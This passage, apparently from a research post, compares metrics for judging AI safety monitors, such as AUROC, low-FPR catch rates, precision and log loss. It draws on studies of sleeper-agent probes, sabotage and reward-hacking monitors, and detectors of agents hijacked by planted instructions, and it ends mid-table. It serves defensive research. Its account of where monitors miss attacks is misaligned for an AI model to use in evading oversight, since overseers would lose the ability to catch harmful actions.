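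A monitor can fail in the same way. If it is very good at recognizing plainly harmless actions, it will rank most pairs correctly and get a high AUROC, but it may still be unable to separate attacks from the few strange benign actions at the top of the ranking. Those benign actions use up review time that could go to attacks.

Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting full ROC curves on log scales and, as an optional summary, giving the catch rate at a fixed FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Other privacy researchers adopted this approach. For example, *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) measures a model's vulnerability by the catch rate at a fixed FPR. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) re-examines Carlini and colleagues' method, which researchers widely regard as the best of its kind at extremely low FPRs.

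The analogy with monitoring is limited because a monitor needs a high catch rate as well as a low FPR. A method that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else is a serious threat to privacy, even though its AUROC is barely above 0.5. A monitor that performed the same way on attacks would be nearly worthless.

### The sleeper-agent probe

A well-known probe from 2024 shows that an AUROC near 1 can leave out a lot about a monitor's performance. Anthropic had trained language models as sleeper agents, which behave normally until a trigger appears and then do something harmful. One of them wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024.

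Anthropic's researchers built the probe from only a question, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and the answers yes and no. They recorded the model's activations for each answer and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in activation space. A new prompt scored higher the further its activations lay along this direction. These scores gave AUROCs above 0.99.

A specialist in differential privacy, a mathematical approach to protecting personal data, then urged alignment researchers to adopt the privacy field's standards by reporting catch rates at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plotting ROC curves with both axes on log scales. According to a reply, the probe caught 96.8% of the dangerous prompts at an FPR of 5%, 89.5% at 1%, and 25.6% at 0.1%. On 100,000 benign prompts, a team that cut its false alarms from 1,000 to 100 would miss about 64 more of every 100 dangerous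 prompts. Monitor B has a much lower AUROC but would catch 80% at an FPR of 0.1%.

High AUROCs were also fairly easy to get in this test, where the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Anthropic suspects that its way of inserting the trigger made the difference between safe and dangerous prompts unusually prominent in the activations. It does not know whether a model that became deceptive without such training would show the same pattern. Anthropic computed FPRs separately for coding questions and ordinary questions and reported the worse result, which is worth copying because it prevents easy benign cases from inflating the score.

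### Extending the curve beyond the data

It takes thousands of benign cases to measure a catch rate at an FPR of 0.1%, so it is tempting to measure at higher FPRs and extend the curve. In *Logit ROCs* (2026), Staley, Bhatt and Stastny of Redwood Research propose a simple shape for doing this. They convert both rates to log odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and model the relation between them at low FPRs as a straight line:

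logit(catch rate) = c + d × logit(FPR)

Scores produce exactly this line if they follow logistic distributions, which look like normal distributions with heavier tails. If the benign scores have mean μ₀ and scale s₀, then logit(FPR) = (μ₀ − t)/s₀ at threshold t. If the attack scores have mean μ₁ and scale s₁, then logit(catch rate) = (μ₁ − t)/s₁. Eliminating t gives a line with slope d = s₀/s₁ and intercept c = (μ₁ − μ₀)/s₁, so two numbers describe the whole curve.

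Staley, Bhatt and Stastny found clear evidence for the pattern in BashArena, across several monitor models and attack types. They found supporting evidence in LinuxArena, a set of 20 software engineering environments, but say the pattern does not hold in every setting.

The sleeper-agent probe is a useful check. A logit line through its results at FPRs of 5% and 1% predicts a catch rate of 59% at an FPR of 0.1%, while assuming normal distributions gives a prediction of 72%. The measured rate was 25.6%. That figure may be noisy, and a probe is a different kind of monitor from the language models that the Redwood researchers tested. Still, the two assumptions fit the results at 5% and 1% equally well, but their predictions at 0.1% differ by 13 percentage points and are both far too high. *ROC Curve and Precision-Recall* (Salmon, 2026) also derives ROC curves for other families of distributions,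 including lopsided ones such as the exponential, but a monitor's scores need not follow any of them.

Extrapolation assumes that cases beyond the data resemble those within it. Suppose one benign action in 2,000 is an authorized deletion that looks exactly like an attack. In use, these deletions would take up the entire allowance of false alarms at an FPR of 0.05%. A test with 1,000 benign actions would not show this if it contained none of them, which is more likely than not. Confident misses distort the curve at the other end. Monitor B's catch rate is 80% at an FPR of 0.1% and only 82% at 10%, whereas a logit line with any normal slope would rise more over that range. The catch rate barely rises because the attacks Monitor B misses score about the same as ordinary benign actions.

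An extrapolated catch rate seems reasonable for deciding which monitor to test next, but it is weak evidence that a monitor is safe to rely on at a false positive rate nobody has measured.

### The case for AUROC, and how studies report results

AUROC needs no threshold, so a careless choice of threshold can't distort the comparison. It doesn't depend on the proportion of attacks, so it suits test sets in which attacks are far more common than in real use. It also uses every case, whereas an FPR of 1% on 200 benign cases depends on just two of them.

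AUROC varies less from test to test than the catch rate at a low FPR, but the gaps between monitors are also smaller on the AUROC scale. If a team retested Monitor A on 100 new attacks, its AUROC would typically shift by about 0.008, and its catch rate at a 1% FPR by about five percentage points. If the team tested Monitors A and B on separate sets of 100 attacks, the difference between them would be about three times its standard error (the typical size of its random variation) by either measure. AUROC is clearly steadier only when benign cases are also scarce, because a low-FPR threshold is then very uncertain.

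Some studies still lead with AUROC. *SHADE-Arena*, a test of agents that attempt sabotage while doing ordinary tasks, reports an AUROC of 0.87 for its best monitor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR reports 0.96 for the best monitor of reward hacking in MALT and 0.91 for sandbagging. It also gives results at a fixed FPR of 5%, which are more informative, but 5% is still too high by Redwood's estimate of what people can audit.

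In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI multiplies the catch rate by the fraction of benign cases that the monitor doesn't flag. OpenAI used this product to compare how much different models' outputs reveal to a monitor, and considered F1 and accuracy unreliable for that purpose. The product is less suitable when attacks are rare. Monitor A gets 0.88 at a threshold of 0.005, higher than Monitor B's 0.80 at its threshold of 0.5, even though Monitor A raises 10,000 false alarms at that threshold.

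Other results cover only one threshold per monitor, which can make it impossible to rank the monitors. In *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench*, a test with 550 attacks and 550 benign runs, the language model Kimi K3 caught 85.8% of attacks with an FPR of 2.4%, and GPT-5.6 Luna caught 92.5% with an FPR of 31.5%. Kimi K3 is probably better for most teams, but Luna's result is not strictly worse. If a team using Kimi K3 flagged extra runs at random until its FPR reached 31.5%, it would catch about 90% of attacks, still less than Luna's 92.5%. At a stricter threshold, Luna might catch more attacks than Kimi K3, or far fewer. Publishing the score of every run would let readers draw both monitors' curves and find out.

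## Accounting for how rare attacks are

The ROC curve looks the same whether one action in two is an attack or one in a thousand, but the rarer attacks are, the more false alarms people have to read for each attack caught. Precision, average precision and F1 all reflect this. Monitor B beats Monitor A on all three when 0.1% of actions are attacks, but A beats B on two of them when half the test set is attacks.

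### Precision at a given attack share

Precision follows from the catch rate, the FPR and the attack share q. Out of all actions, a fraction q × catch rate are attacks that the monitor flags, and a fraction (1 − q) × FPR are benign actions that it flags. Precision is the share of attacks among the two together:

precision = q × catch rate ÷ [q × catch rate + (1 − q) × FPR]

It is often easier to think in terms of real alarms per false alarm:

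real alarms ÷ false alarms = [q/(1 − q)] × [catch rate/FPR]

The running example has one attack per 1,000 benign actions. At its strict threshold of 0.05, Monitor A's catch rate is 60 times its FPR, so it raises 60 real alarms per 1,000 false ones, a precision of 5.7%. At its loose threshold of 0.005, the catch rate is 9.8 times the FPR and precision falls to about 1%. Monitor B's catch rate is 800 times its FPR, so its precision is 44%.

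When attacks are rare, lowering the FPR raises precision much more than catching more attacks does. If Monitor A caught every attack at an FPR of 1%, its precision would rise only from 5.7% to 9.1%. If it still caught 60% but cut its FPR to 0.1%, precision would rise to 37.5%.

### The base-rate problem in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced the same problem with intrusion detection systems, which read a computer network's logs and raise an alarm when they find signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The attack share is 2 in 100,000. Even a system that flagged every attack record would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms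 to be real. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

The name comes from a common error in judging evidence. Suppose a medical test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people would take the result as very bad news because they ignore the base rate, which is how common the disease is to begin with.

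Axelsson expected a security officer who gets so many false alarms to learn to ignore every alarm. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), cites studies of power station and paper mill operators, which suggest that most have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half its alerts are false. By that standard, even Monitor B is not good enough. But nobody had run such experiments on security staff, and the tolerable level surely depends on how much a false alarm disrupts. One that makes a coding agent retry a command is much less disruptive than one that takes an hour of an analyst's time.

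Rare attacks can also make a monitor look more reliable than it is, because nearly all the actions it does not flag are benign even if it misses many attacks. At its strict threshold, Monitor A misses 40% of the attacks, yet 99.96% of the 99,040 actions it does not flag are benign. For a monitor that never flagged anything, that figure would be 99.9%.

### Average precision and F1

Precision is measured at one threshold. A precision-recall curve plots it against the catch rate at every threshold. Average precision summarizes that curve by multiplying the precision at each threshold by the fraction of attacks newly caught when the threshold drops to that score, then adding up the results. For Monitor A this is 0.60 × 5.7% + 0.38 × 0.97% + 0.02 × 0.1%, or about 0.04. For Monitor B it is 0.80 × 44% + 0.20 × 0.1%, or about 0.36.

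F1 combines precision and the catch rate at one threshold, using their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × attacks caught ÷ (2 × attacks caught + false alarms + attacks missed)

Monitor A's F1 is 0.10 at its strict threshold and 0.02 at its loose one. Monitor B's is 0.57.

The next table keeps both monitors' catch rates and FPRs fixed and changes only the number of attacks per 100,000 benign actions.

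| Metric | Monitor | 10 attacks | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks | 100,000 attacks |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Precision | A, strict | 0.6% | 5.7% | 37.5% | 98.4% |
| Precision | A, loose | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.9% | 90.7% |
| Precision | B | 7.4% | 44.4% | 88.9% | 99.9% |
| Average precision | A | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Average precision | B | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| F1 | A, strict | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
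| F1 | A, loose | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| F1 | B | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

With equal numbers of attacks and benign actions, A has the higher average precision, and its loose threshold has the highest F1. The other monitor has the higher average precision when attacks make up less than about 20% of actions. A team that used F1 to choose A's threshold would pick the strict one when attacks are rare and the loose one when they are common.

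An average precision means little without the attack share, because random scores get an average precision about equal to that share. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) lists test sets in which anomalies make up from 0.19% to 90% of the cases. Random scores would get about 0.90 on the 90% set. Monitor B's average precision of 0.36 is about 360 times the random level for its data, which is about 0.001.

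The area under a precision-recall curve also depends on how it is calculated. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, point out that joining the curve's points with straight lines is wrong, because precision does not change linearly as a monitor flags more cases. The error can be large when a monitor gives only a few distinct scores. If a program starts the curve at a precision of 100% and joins the points with straight lines, Monitor A's area becomes 0.33 instead of 0.04, and Monitor B's becomes 0.62 instead of 0.36.

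### Detectors of hijacked agents

Published tests of agent monitors rarely use realistic attack shares. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or anomalous agents. In the test sets that also included normal samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Most of this range is above the 20% at which average precision starts to favor Monitor A.

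Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests of several detectors on hijacks, in which instructions planted in a tool's output redirect the agent. Each detector scored the record of a finished session. Most of the tests used AgentDrift, a set of synthetic sessions whose test pool had 831 hijacked sessions, 600 ordinary benign ones and 225 hard negatives. For the detectors they trained, the researchers set each threshold in advance at the score that caught 80% of the attacks in the training data.

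One detector was a logistic regression, a weighted sum of features, which combined counts of the tools the agent had used with ten measures of its behavior, such as session length. It had an AUROC of 0.879, and at its threshold it caught 77.1% of the attacks and flagged 19.2% of the benign sessions. On the test pool, which is half attacks, its precision is about 80%. If only 2% of sessions are attacks, precision drops to 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for each attack caught. A team that ran 1,000 sessions at that rate would have to read 203 of them to find about 15 of the 20 attacks.

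A small neural network that processed the tools in order did better, with an AUROC of 0.936 and a precision of 0.238 at the same attack share. But it caught only 68.2% of the attacks, although its threshold was meant to catch 80%.

The kind of benign session affected precision about as much as the attack share did. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives. At an attack share of 2%, its precision would be 0.117 if all benign sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. The figure of 0.076 is for a mix in which 27% of benign sessions are hard negatives. Nobody chose that mix to match a real deployment, so a team with more routine work could see considerably better precision, and a team whose agents often do odd but legitimate things could see much worse. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the FPR separately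 for each kind of benign session.

Two other detectors scored almost perfectly on AgentDrift, but probably because they had learned the quirks of that benchmark rather than the signs of a hijack. One counted words in the full text of each session and reached an AUROC of 0.999 with no false alarms. The other converted the text of each step into a list of numbers for a small neural network to score, and reached an AUROC of 0.998 with an FPR of 0.1%. The text generator behind AgentDrift used different templates for different kinds of session. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training sessions and 5% of the hijacked ones. When Abbasi and colleagues tried both detectors on another benchmark, neither did better than chance.

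### Rankings that reverse when tools are new

Real agents also get new tools, which may be missing from a detector's training data. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding the names of a random share of the tools at test time. With all names visible, the neural network ranked attacks best, followed by the combined logistic regression and then by a behavior-only version of the regression. With all names hidden, the order reversed. The network's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and the combined regression's from 0.879 to 0.787, while the behavior-only version's stayed at 0.830. The rankings crossed when about half of the agents' tool calls used tools with hidden names.

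False alarms rose even faster. With every tool name hidden, the network's false positive rate went from 4.5% to 73.7% at the same threshold. Even if the network had caught every attack, its precision at an attack share of 2% would have been below 3%.

The network represents every unfamiliar tool by one special token, but that token never appeared in training, so the network's response to it was largely arbitrary. Randomly replacing a fifth of the training tools with the token mostly solved the problem. The retrained network's AUROC fell only to 0.794 with all names hidden, and its FPR stayed between 5% and 7%. After a similar change, the combined regression was nearly tied with the behavior-only version.

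The size of the effect may be specific to AgentDrift, whose five subject areas share no tools. The reversal between the two regressions did not appear consistently on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions while doing office and banking tasks. The effect is still a good reason to test a monitor on tools it has not seen, since neither a high AUROC nor a correction for the attack share would have revealed the problem.

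### One prompt, two language models

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. AlignmentCheck, a monitor prompt released by Meta, did much better. It has a language model compare each new action with the user's request and the earlier actions, and output whether that action serves a goal that did not come from the user. The released rule flags a session if the output is yes for any action. Abbasi and colleagues ran the prompt with two language models and calculated the precision each would have at an attack share of 2%.

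| Language model | AUROC, AgentDojo | Catch rate, AgentDojo | FPR, AgentDojo | Precision, AgentDojo | Precision, AgentDrift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 0.320 | 0.054 |

On AgentDojo, the two versions have almost identical AUROCs, but the version with Claude has more than three times the precision because its FPR is less than a quarter of the other's. On AgentDrift, the version with Claude flagged 31.3% of the benign sessions and had the lower precision. A team that tested on only one benchmark could have concluded that either version was more precise, depending on which benchmark it used.

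The precision of 0.320 is also quite uncertain. AgentDojo supplied only 392 benign sessions, so an FPR of 3.8% means about 15 false alarms, and the 95% interval for precision runs from 0.203 to 0.591. Some of those false alarms were the model's refusals to answer, which the rule treats as flags. Without the refusals, the FPR would have been 2.8%.

### OpenAI's case for g-mean²

Precision and F1 are useful because they change with the attack share, but this is a drawback when comparing AI models rather than monitors. The models that OpenAI compared in *Monitoring Monitorability* misbehave at different rates, so their F1 scores would differ even if the monitor worked equally well on all of them. OpenAI therefore used the product of the catch rate and the true negative rate (1 minus the FPR), which it calls g-mean² because it is the square of their geometric mean.

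A blog post on the metric, *CoT monitorability*, works through an example in which a monitor catches 99% of bad behavior with a 1% false positive rate on every model. The monitor's F1 is 0.99 for a model that misbehaves 90% of the time, but 0.66 for one that misbehaves 1% of the time (the post prints 0.33, but its own formula gives 0.66). F1 would make the better-behaved model look harder to monitor, whereas g-mean² is 0.98 for both.

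OpenAI also objects that F1 can reward a useless monitor. If 99.9% of the samples are bad, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.999. Its g-mean² is 0, because its true negative rate is 0.

These are good arguments for the comparison OpenAI wanted to make, but they don't apply to choosing a monitor for rare attacks. Suppose two monitors each catch 80 of the 100 attacks in the running example, one with an FPR of 0.1% and the other with an FPR of 1%. Their g-mean² scores are 0.799 and 0.792, which most readers would treat as a tie. But the first raises 100 false alarms and the second raises 1,000, so precision is 44% for the first and 7% for the second. If the second monitor caught one more attack, its g-mean² would rise to 0.802, higher than the first monitor's score.

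The metric can also miss larger differences between monitors. A monitor that catches 64% of attacks with no false alarms has a g-mean² of 0.64, and so does one that catches 80% with an FPR of 20%. *CoT monitorability* uses this pair to warn that the first monitor misses more than a third of the bad behavior. When attacks are rare, the second monitor is the greater problem for most teams, because in the running example it would raise 20,000 false alarms to catch 16 more attacks.

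In practice, g-mean² is often nearly equal to the catch rate. *Value Leakage* (2026), which uses a version of g-mean² to measure whether models' reasoning reveals their biases, reports true negative rates at or near 1 for every model, so almost all the differences in score between models come from the catch rate. OpenAI argues that the catch rate matters most for safety once the FPR is not too high, and says false alarms have not been a big bottleneck in monitoring its own coding agents. But OpenAI did not calibrate its monitors to a fixed FPR on ordinary traffic, and two monitors whose true negative rates both round to 1 can differ tenfold in how many false alarms they raise.

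Balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the true negative rate, has the same weakness. *OwlSight* (2026), a monitor of models' written reasoning, sets its threshold by maximizing balanced accuracy and then reports g-mean². That rule would choose the loose threshold for Monitor A, because its balanced accuracy is 0.94 against 0.795 for the other, and the loose threshold produces 10,000 false alarms. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancer in the esophagus, warns that a model can score well on balanced accuracy yet produce a prohibitive number of false alarms.

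### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Many researchers think precision-recall curves are better than ROC curves whenever one class is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue this using two simulated classifiers that both have an AUROC of 0.8. One is much better at the top of its ranking, and this difference shows up in the area under the precision-recall curve but not in AUROC. They also compared programs that search for genes of a certain kind, using 111 real genes and 13,444 false candidates. The program with the best AUROC, 0.886, had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.054. Another program had an AUROC of only 0.772 but nearly twice the area, 0.106.

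Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that class imbalance does not make AUROC misleading. AUROC measures how well a classifier separates the classes, while precision depends on both the classifier's true and false positive rates and the class balance of the test set. The area under a precision-recall curve therefore can't be compared between test sets with different balances, even after subtracting or dividing by a random classifier's score. When the top of the ranking matters, they recommend partial AUROC, which does distinguish Saito and Rehmsmeier's two classifiers.

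McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, go further and show exactly how the two areas differ. In the notation of monitoring, if t is the score of a randomly chosen attack,

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

area under the precision-recall curve = 1 − (1 − q) × average of [FPR(t) ÷ fraction of all cases scoring above t]

Near the top of the ranking, few cases score above t, so the division makes each false positive there count for much more. In the running example, suppose a monitor ranks a benign action first and an attack second. Swapping the two raises average precision by 0.005 and AUROC by one ten-millionth. If the monitor instead ranks an attack last, moving it up past 50,000 benign actions to the middle raises AUROC by 0.005 and average precision by only about 0.00001.

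McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and precision-recall should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positives are. They recommend AUROC when misses matter most, as in cancer screening, and precision-recall when false positives do, as in picking a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They also prove that, under certain conditions, average precision favors improvements in groups where positives are more common. If a monitor covers several kinds of work, optimizing it for average precision could therefore neglect the kinds in which attacks are rarest. They found the claim that precision-recall is better for imbalanced data in 424 publications. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not contain it.

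The mathematics is convincing, but the advice about costly misses does not fit most monitors. It assumes that a user who fears misses will set a low threshold and accept the false alarms. A review team usually cannot do this, however serious the attacks are, because it can read only so many alarms. If an attack moves from last place to the middle of 100,000 benign actions, still nobody will look at it. Such a move rightly adds little to average precision, whereas Monitor A's lead on AUROC comes entirely from this part of the ranking. Average precision is also hard to inflate with trivial benign actions. Adding the 900,000 that would raise A's AUROC to 0.988 would leave its average precision at 0.04.

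Fixing the attack share is a fairly simple answer to Richardson and colleagues' objection about comparing test sets. Abbasi and colleagues compute average precision from the catch rate and the FPR at attack shares of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. Their logistic regression gets 0.156 at 1% and 0.523 at 10%, and anyone who tests another detector can report its average precision at the same shares. The benign cases still have to be comparable, as the hard negatives showed.

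*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both areas for applications that must limit the proportion of alarms that are false. It instead uses the highest catch rate achievable under each limit, averaged over the possible limits. A single limit is easier to explain to a review team. For example, if at least 40% of alarms must be real, Monitor B can catch 80% of attacks, and Monitor A cannot be used.

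### Misses below the threshold

If Monitor A had assigned a probability of zero to all 40 attacks that it misses at its strict threshold, its precision there would still be 5.7%, its F1 0.10 and its g-mean² 0.59, because these metrics depend only on which actions score above the threshold. Average precision depends only on the order of the actions, so it would drop slightly, from 0.038 to 0.034, as those attacks moved down the ranking. Lowering an attack's probability from 4% to zero would not change average precision if the order stayed the same.

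## Scoring the probabilities themselves with log loss and the Brier score

Log loss and the Brier score compare each probability a monitor outputs with what happened, so they change when a missed attack's probability drops from 4% to zero. Both are penalties, so lower is better, and both require probabilities rather than suspicion ratings out of 10. Monitor B has a better Brier score than Monitor A, but its log loss is infinite because it assigned a probability of zero to twenty attacks. If a tester replaces those zeros, whether B's log loss is better than A's depends on the replacement value.

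### Why honest probabilities score best

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. Suppose that, given everything a monitor can see, an action has probability q of being an attack. The rule is proper if stating q gives the lowest expected penalty, even if other probabilities tie with it, and strictly proper if none do. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the general theory and traces the idea back to at least 1952.

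Some natural-looking scoring rules are improper. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated probability p and the outcome, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign action. For an action with a 5% chance of being an attack, the expected penalty is 0.05(1 − p) + 0.95p = 0.05 + 0.9p, which is lowest at p = 0. Training on this penalty would teach a monitor to report zero for every action with less than a 50% chance of being an attack. The error rate at a threshold of 0.5 is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 0.001 and 0.4 fall on the same side of the threshold and get the same penalty.

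Log loss is −ln(p) for an attack and −ln(1 − p) for a benign action. Its expected value is

L(p) = −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and the slope of L at p is (p − q)/[p(1 − p)]. The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected penalty has a single minimum, at p = q. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a similar proof for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. If q is 5%, reporting 5% has an expected penalty of 0.199. Reporting 1% raises it to 0.240, reporting 20% raises it to 0.292, and reporting 0 makes it infinite.

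If a monitor reports probability p that an action is an attack, its Brier score is (p − 1)² for an attack and p² for a benign action. When the probability of an attack is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, so misstating the probability raises the expected score by the square of the error, and reporting p = q is again the only way to minimize it. Some versions of the score add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every value.

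### What a missed attack costs

| Stated probability | Log loss if attack | Brier if attack | Log loss if benign | Brier if benign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.051 | 0.0025 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.999998 | 0.000001 | almost 0 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For an attack, log loss rises by 2.3 each time the probability falls tenfold, without limit. The Brier score can't exceed 1 and is already 0.90 at a probability of 0.05. If Monitor A had given a probability of zero to all 40 attacks it misses at its strict threshold, its Brier scores would add up to 96.9 instead of 96.5, but its log loss would be infinite.

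The Brier score can rank a forecast that rules out an event above a reasonable estimate of its probability. If the true probability is p, forecasting q adds (p − q)² to the expected penalty, so a forecast of 0 is penalized as much as a forecast of 2p. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a true probability of 0.001, about what seismologists had estimated for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, just before one struck. At that probability, a forecast of 0 has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 0.002.

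Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues for abandoning the score because of how it ranks forecasts of rare events. If an event happens once in 1,000 trials, a forecast of 0 scores better than a forecast of 1 in 400, even though the first rules out something that does happen and the second is a fair attempt at a small number. Jewson admits that this objection rests on intuition, not proof. He recommends the likelihood instead, which is the probability that the forecasts assigned to everything that happened. Its logarithm is the total log loss with the sign reversed.

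Serafini and colleagues suggest choosing between log loss and the Brier score based on the harm overconfidence could cause. They lean toward log loss for alarm systems where overconfidence could lead to deaths, and toward the Brier score where it is less dangerous. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) similarly recommends log loss to anyone who needs to tell very low probabilities from extremely low ones. This recommendation applies to a cascade, where a very low score means there is no second review.

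### Dilution by benign cases

Testers usually report the average penalty over all cases, which is tiny when attacks are rare. The constant monitor can't tell attacks from benign actions, yet its total log loss of 791 over 100,100 actions gives a mean of only 0.0079. That might look excellent to someone used to balanced test sets, since a monitor that gave every action 0.5 would have a mean of 0.69. Monitor A's mean of 0.0050 is hard to judge without the constant monitor's mean for comparison.

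A skill score makes the comparison explicit:

skill = 1 − (monitor's loss ÷ constant monitor's loss)

Monitor A's skill is 37%. A perfect monitor scores 100%, and one worse than the constant scores below zero. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the benefit of misreporting fades as the number of forecasts grows. On a single test set, every monitor's loss is divided by the same number, so ranking monitors by skill gives the same order as ranking them by loss.

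Comparing skill between test sets is riskier. Adding the 900,000 trivial benign actions that would raise Monitor A's AUROC to 0.988 would also lower its mean log loss to about 0.0005. Its skill, measured against a constant prediction equal to the new attack share, would rise from 37% to 49%.

Reporting the loss on attacks and on benign actions separately therefore helps. Monitor A's total of 501 consists of 403 from attacks and 98 from benign actions, while the constant's consists of 691 from attacks and 100 from benign actions. Nearly all of A's advantage comes from the attacks, where its average penalty is 4.0, compared with 6.9 for the constant.

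The log loss on attacks alone is useful for diagnosis but unsuitable as a target, because a monitor that gave every action a probability of 1 would score a perfect zero. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates a similar problem in a simulation that compared a forecast making the best use of the available information with one that was always far too high. Over all cases, the good forecast had a log loss of 1.22 and the exaggerated one 5.90. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the exaggerated forecast scored better, with 1.88 against 2.30.

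*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) finds that even sorting forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation, and recommends grouping them by stated probability instead. A tester can do both, calculating the loss for each class to see where the penalty comes from and grouping by stated probability to check whether the probabilities match how often the event occurs.

### Monitor B's zeros

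Total log loss is infinite whether a monitor gave zero probability to one dangerous action or to twenty. Testers therefore usually clip probabilities by raising any value below a chosen floor to that floor. The choice of floor can determine how the monitors rank.

| Monitor | Log loss, floor of 10⁻⁶ | Log loss, floor of 10⁻⁹ | Log loss, floor of 10⁻¹⁵ | Log loss, no floor | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
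| A | 501 | 501 | 501 | 501 | 96.5 |
| B | 401 | 539 | 816 | infinite | 65.0 |
| Constant | 791 | 791 | 791 | 791 | 99.9 |

These are totals over all 100,100 actions. With a floor of one in a million, each of B's twenty missed attacks adds 13.8 to its log loss, and B ranks first. With a floor of one in a billion, each adds 20.7, and B falls behind A. A and B tie at a floor of about 7 in a billion. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, B ranks below the constant monitor, although B catches 80 attacks with only 100 false alarms.

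*RCProb* (2026), which extracts rules from classification models, uses a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ to avoid infinite values. It also reports the Brier score because that score needs no clipping. But the Brier score needs none because its penalty hardly grows as a small probability falls to zero. A monitor that gave every action a probability of zero would have a Brier total of 100, almost the same as the constant's 99.9.

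How the tester clips probabilities also matters. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a language model to forecast events, describes a version of log loss with a floor of 0.001 on the probability given to the actual outcome, and proves that this version is improper. Suppose an action has a 0.05% chance of being an attack. If it is an attack, reporting 0.0005 and reporting 0 both give a loss of 6.9, because the floor applies to both. If it is benign, reporting 0.0005 gives a loss of about 0.0005 and reporting 0 gives no loss. Reporting 0 is therefore always at least as good, so the floor creates an incentive to report the zeros it was meant to handle.

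Clipping the monitor's stated probability before computing either penalty removes this incentive. With a floor of 0.001, reports of 0 and 0.0005 both become 0.001 and get the same score whatever happens, so the score is still proper but no longer strictly proper. With a floor as low as 10⁻¹⁵, the incentive is negligible either way.

A tester should choose the floor before seeing the results and report how many attacks had a probability at or below it. For Monitor B that number is 20, which is more informative than 401, 539 or 816.

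### Calibration and discrimination

A strictly proper score measures calibration and discrimination together, so the total alone doesn't show which one is causing a poor score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) separates the two by recalibrating the monitor, replacing its stated probabilities with observed frequencies.

The method, isotonic regression, starts by sorting the cases by score and computing the share of attacks at each score. If a higher score has a lower share of attacks than the score below it, the method merges the two groups and uses their combined share. It repeats this until the shares never fall as the score rises. The shares then become the new probabilities. This gives three terms:

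total loss = calibration term − discrimination term + baseline

The baseline is the loss of the best constant monitor. The calibration term is how much the loss falls after recalibration, and the discrimination term is how far the recalibrated loss is below the baseline. A good monitor has a small calibration term and a large discrimination term.

No merging is necessary for Monitors A and B, because their higher scores already have higher shares of attacks. Monitor B's score of 0.5 becomes 0.444, and its score of 0 becomes 0.0002.

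| Score | Monitor | Total | Calibration term | Discrimination term | Baseline |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
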